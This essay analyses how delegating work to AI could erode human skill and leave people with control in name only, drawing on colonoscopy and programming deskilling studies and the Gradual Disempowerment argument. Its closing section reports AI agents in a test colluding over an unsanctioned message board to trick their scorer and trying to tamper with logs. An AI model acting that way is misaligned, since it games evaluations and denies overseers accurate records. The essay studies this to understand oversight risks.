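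Some researchers now fear a gradual loss of control, in which people's real influence over AI, and over the institutions that use it, declines in many small steps. A similar fear appears in the interview, but without an explanation of how slow changes would make people lose control. Coeckelbergh's argument about masters offers part of an explanation.

### From delegation to control in name only

1. People hand a task to an AI system.
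2. They lose the skill to do it, and newcomers never acquire it.
3. They can no longer check the system's work or take the task back.
4. They may still overrule the system or switch it off, but they don't know when they should and can't afford to, so they control it in name only.

The first two links come from Coeckelbergh, as does the part of the third about being unable to take the task back, which makes a master vulnerable in his sense. The point about checking and the fourth link are additions. Coeckelbergh's master suffers when the machine fails or stops, whereas people could lose control of a system that runs well but does something they wouldn't have chosen.

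The third link is the weakest, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Someone who has never baked can tell that a loaf is burnt. Checking is harder when the result shows up late, as when a doctor misses a growth that becomes a cancer years afterwards. The chain therefore applies mainly to work that only a skilled person can judge when it is done.

The fourth link also needs an explanation of why people who see the problem don't pay to maintain the skill. Coeckelbergh suggests only that people won't notice the problem.

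### Do people lose the skill?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested the second link in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, but they used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors also kept working without it. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and AI exposure was still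 associated with lower detection after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

It is hard to know whether AI caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The drop was also largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, so part of it could be chance. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience can hardly have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they had lost a habit of attention, which they might recover much faster than a skill.

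After the AI system was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with it and 22.4% on days without it. Even the rate with AI was no better than the 28.4% they had managed before they had the system. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may therefore exaggerate its benefit. This matters for control because a hospital that relied on such a comparison could conclude that it needed the system more than ever, even though the system had created some of that need.

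A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, their rates before and after the AI period did not differ significantly.

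The Norwegian trial was larger and planned in advance, and it removed the AI, so it is the better test of whether doctors can take the task back. But it had no control group either, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop of about five percentage points. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in spotting them. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, had joined Budzyń and Romańczyk in describing the Polish study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

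Other evidence is thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

In a letter about that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave the spotting to AI may use their attention better, for instance by exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' remaining skills lapse, so they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Bainbridge recommended the same kind of practice for plant operators forty years earlier. Hospitals could also use the separate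 records to see whether their doctors were getting worse.

A randomised experiment addresses a different case, that of newcomers who never acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, two tasks with a software library that none of them knew. One group could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code at any time, and the other worked by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

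Programmers were randomly assigned to use the assistant or not, so the experiment is better evidence of cause than either colonoscopy study. It also bears on the third link, since people who can't find errors can't check an AI system's code. But the quiz came straight after the tasks and covered one library, so it can't show whether these programmers would still be behind a year later. The paper also doesn't show that those with the assistant were slower, and Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions readers who treat it as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber".

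How the programmers used the assistant seems to matter as much as whether they had it. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI. That fits Coeckelbergh's distinction between delegating a task and doing it with a machine's help. Two others let the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Two people are too few to prove much, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the keener ones may simply have asked more questions. Still, these two people's scores suggest that people who make the effort can delegate work and understand it well enough to check it.

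Neither the Polish study nor the programming experiment measures alienation or loss of control over AI. Adenoma counts and quiz scores can't show whether a doctor feels more distant from her patients, and the Polish centres' system switched itself on and off by date, as they intended. At most, the two studies support the claim that delegation weakens skill. Neither tests the further claim that weaker skill leaves people with control in name only, which remains an argument.

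### Needing the machine, and no longer being needed

The best-known account of gradual loss of control relies on a different mechanism. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to participate. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without them. Shops stock what customers want because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to die out with those communities.

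If AI takes over the work, people lose this second kind of influence, and Kulveit and colleagues think the first kind weakens with it. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Norway is a partial counterexample because it is rich in oil and thoroughly democratic, though it also taxes wages.

The changes can reinforce each other. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on them. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. Firms and states that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't. This competition provides the explanation missing from the fourth link, since people may see what they are losing but be unable to stop without falling behind.

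Coeckelbergh's master grows weaker because he needs the machine, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes citizens who grow weaker because nobody needs them. In Hegel's story, these citizens would be closer to the slave, who has a hold over his master because the master can't eat without him. Replacing the slave with a machine removes that hold and makes the master depend on the machine instead, so a single replacement can weaken them both.

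Suppose a government lets AI systems assess every tax return. The inspectors who could work through a company's accounts retire, and their successors approve what the systems produce. After fifteen years nobody in the office can tell whether a large company has paid the right amount, and the minister can't switch the systems off because the government would run out of money before it had trained new inspectors. The government has become dependent and vulnerable in the way Coeckelbergh describes. It has also lost the ability to check the systems' work, and its control over them is only nominal.

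Over the same years, companies replace most of their staff with AI, and tax on their profits replaces tax on wages. The government now has less to fear from angry workers, because their strikes would cost it little tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this mechanism. When a woman disputes her bill, the official she meets can't explain it, and the government has little reason to find someone who can.

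If only one of these changes happened, mistakes could still be corrected. A government that still depended on taxes from its citizens' wages would have good reason to retrain its inspectors, and skilled inspectors could still correct a bill even if the government had lost interest in the taxpayer. If both happen, the office can't correct mistakes and the government has no reason to fix that.

The two arguments also overlap on training. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI will probably take over, even before it does. A student who expects software to do the accounts won't train as an inspector, so the skill could disappear before anyone delegates the task.

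Their proposals include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. Coeckelbergh's argument is a useful addition because a tax inspector who has never assessed a return by hand can satisfy such a law by signing every page. The law would also have to require inspectors to practise assessing returns by hand.

### Who would lose control?

The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that some people would stay in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still own the companies and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. It also questions how a few dozen political leaders and company heads could lose power if their AI systems did what they wanted and told them the truth, since they would see the danger coming and have every reason to cooperate. It finds the story convincing only if AI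 doesn't do what people want or a few people end up with nearly all the power. Its guess is that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

One of the paper's authors writes, in a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve problems that require cooperation. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might make peace or find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The author is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

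The objection is strong against the claim that all people would lose control, but it is less reassuring for anyone who isn't among the few still in control. In the tax office example, the woman with the wrong bill is little better off if six people control the systems than if nobody does.

The objection also assumes that the leaders' AI systems give them truthful reports, and Coeckelbergh's argument raises the question of how they would know. Leaders who had handed over all their work and dismissed the people who understood it would have to trust those reports. They could use a second AI system to check the first, but they would then have to trust the second. The few people still in charge would be masters in exactly Coeckelbergh's sense, and they would be more dependent than any earlier masters.

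Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes another criticism that also applies to Coeckelbergh, which is that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process down, such as protests or changes in public opinion. The colonoscopy studies are a small example of such opposition, since doctors suspected a problem, published it, argued about it and proposed practice without AI within months. Coeckelbergh's fear of changes that nobody notices looks exaggerated in a profession that measures its results. It is more plausible when people use AI for letters or advice, because most of them don't record how well they would have done alone.

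Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that competition could defeat the resistance. Doctors can agree to practise without AI because they won't lose patients to a rival hospital by doing so, but a company in a price war may not be able to do the same.

### When the machine doesn't do as it is told

The machine in Coeckelbergh's argument has no aims of its own, and the master's troubles come from relying on it. His argument leaves out the possibility that an AI system might work against the people in charge. In the interview, he said that machines can't take over because people have ethical judgement, use their emotions, adapt to situations and find creative solutions, which a machine "can never do".

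In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). That August, Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found AI agents using an unsanctioned message board during a test and working together for days to trick the program that scored them.

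The proof shows that AI can find creative solutions, at least in mathematics. It isn't evidence about ethical judgement or emotion, so that part of Coeckelbergh's reasoning could still be right. But the agents in the test didn't need ethical judgement to get round the rules. Coeckelbergh said in the interview that letting AI make many decisions is dangerous because it has no body and nothing to lose. That is a good reason for people to keep making the decisions, but it doesn't show that they will.

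According to Greenblatt, the agents tried, among other things, to tamper with logs, the records people would use to find out what had happened. In the chain from delegation to loss of control, people can't check the machine's work because they have lost the skill. But even a skilled inspector who practices regularly can't check it if her records are false.
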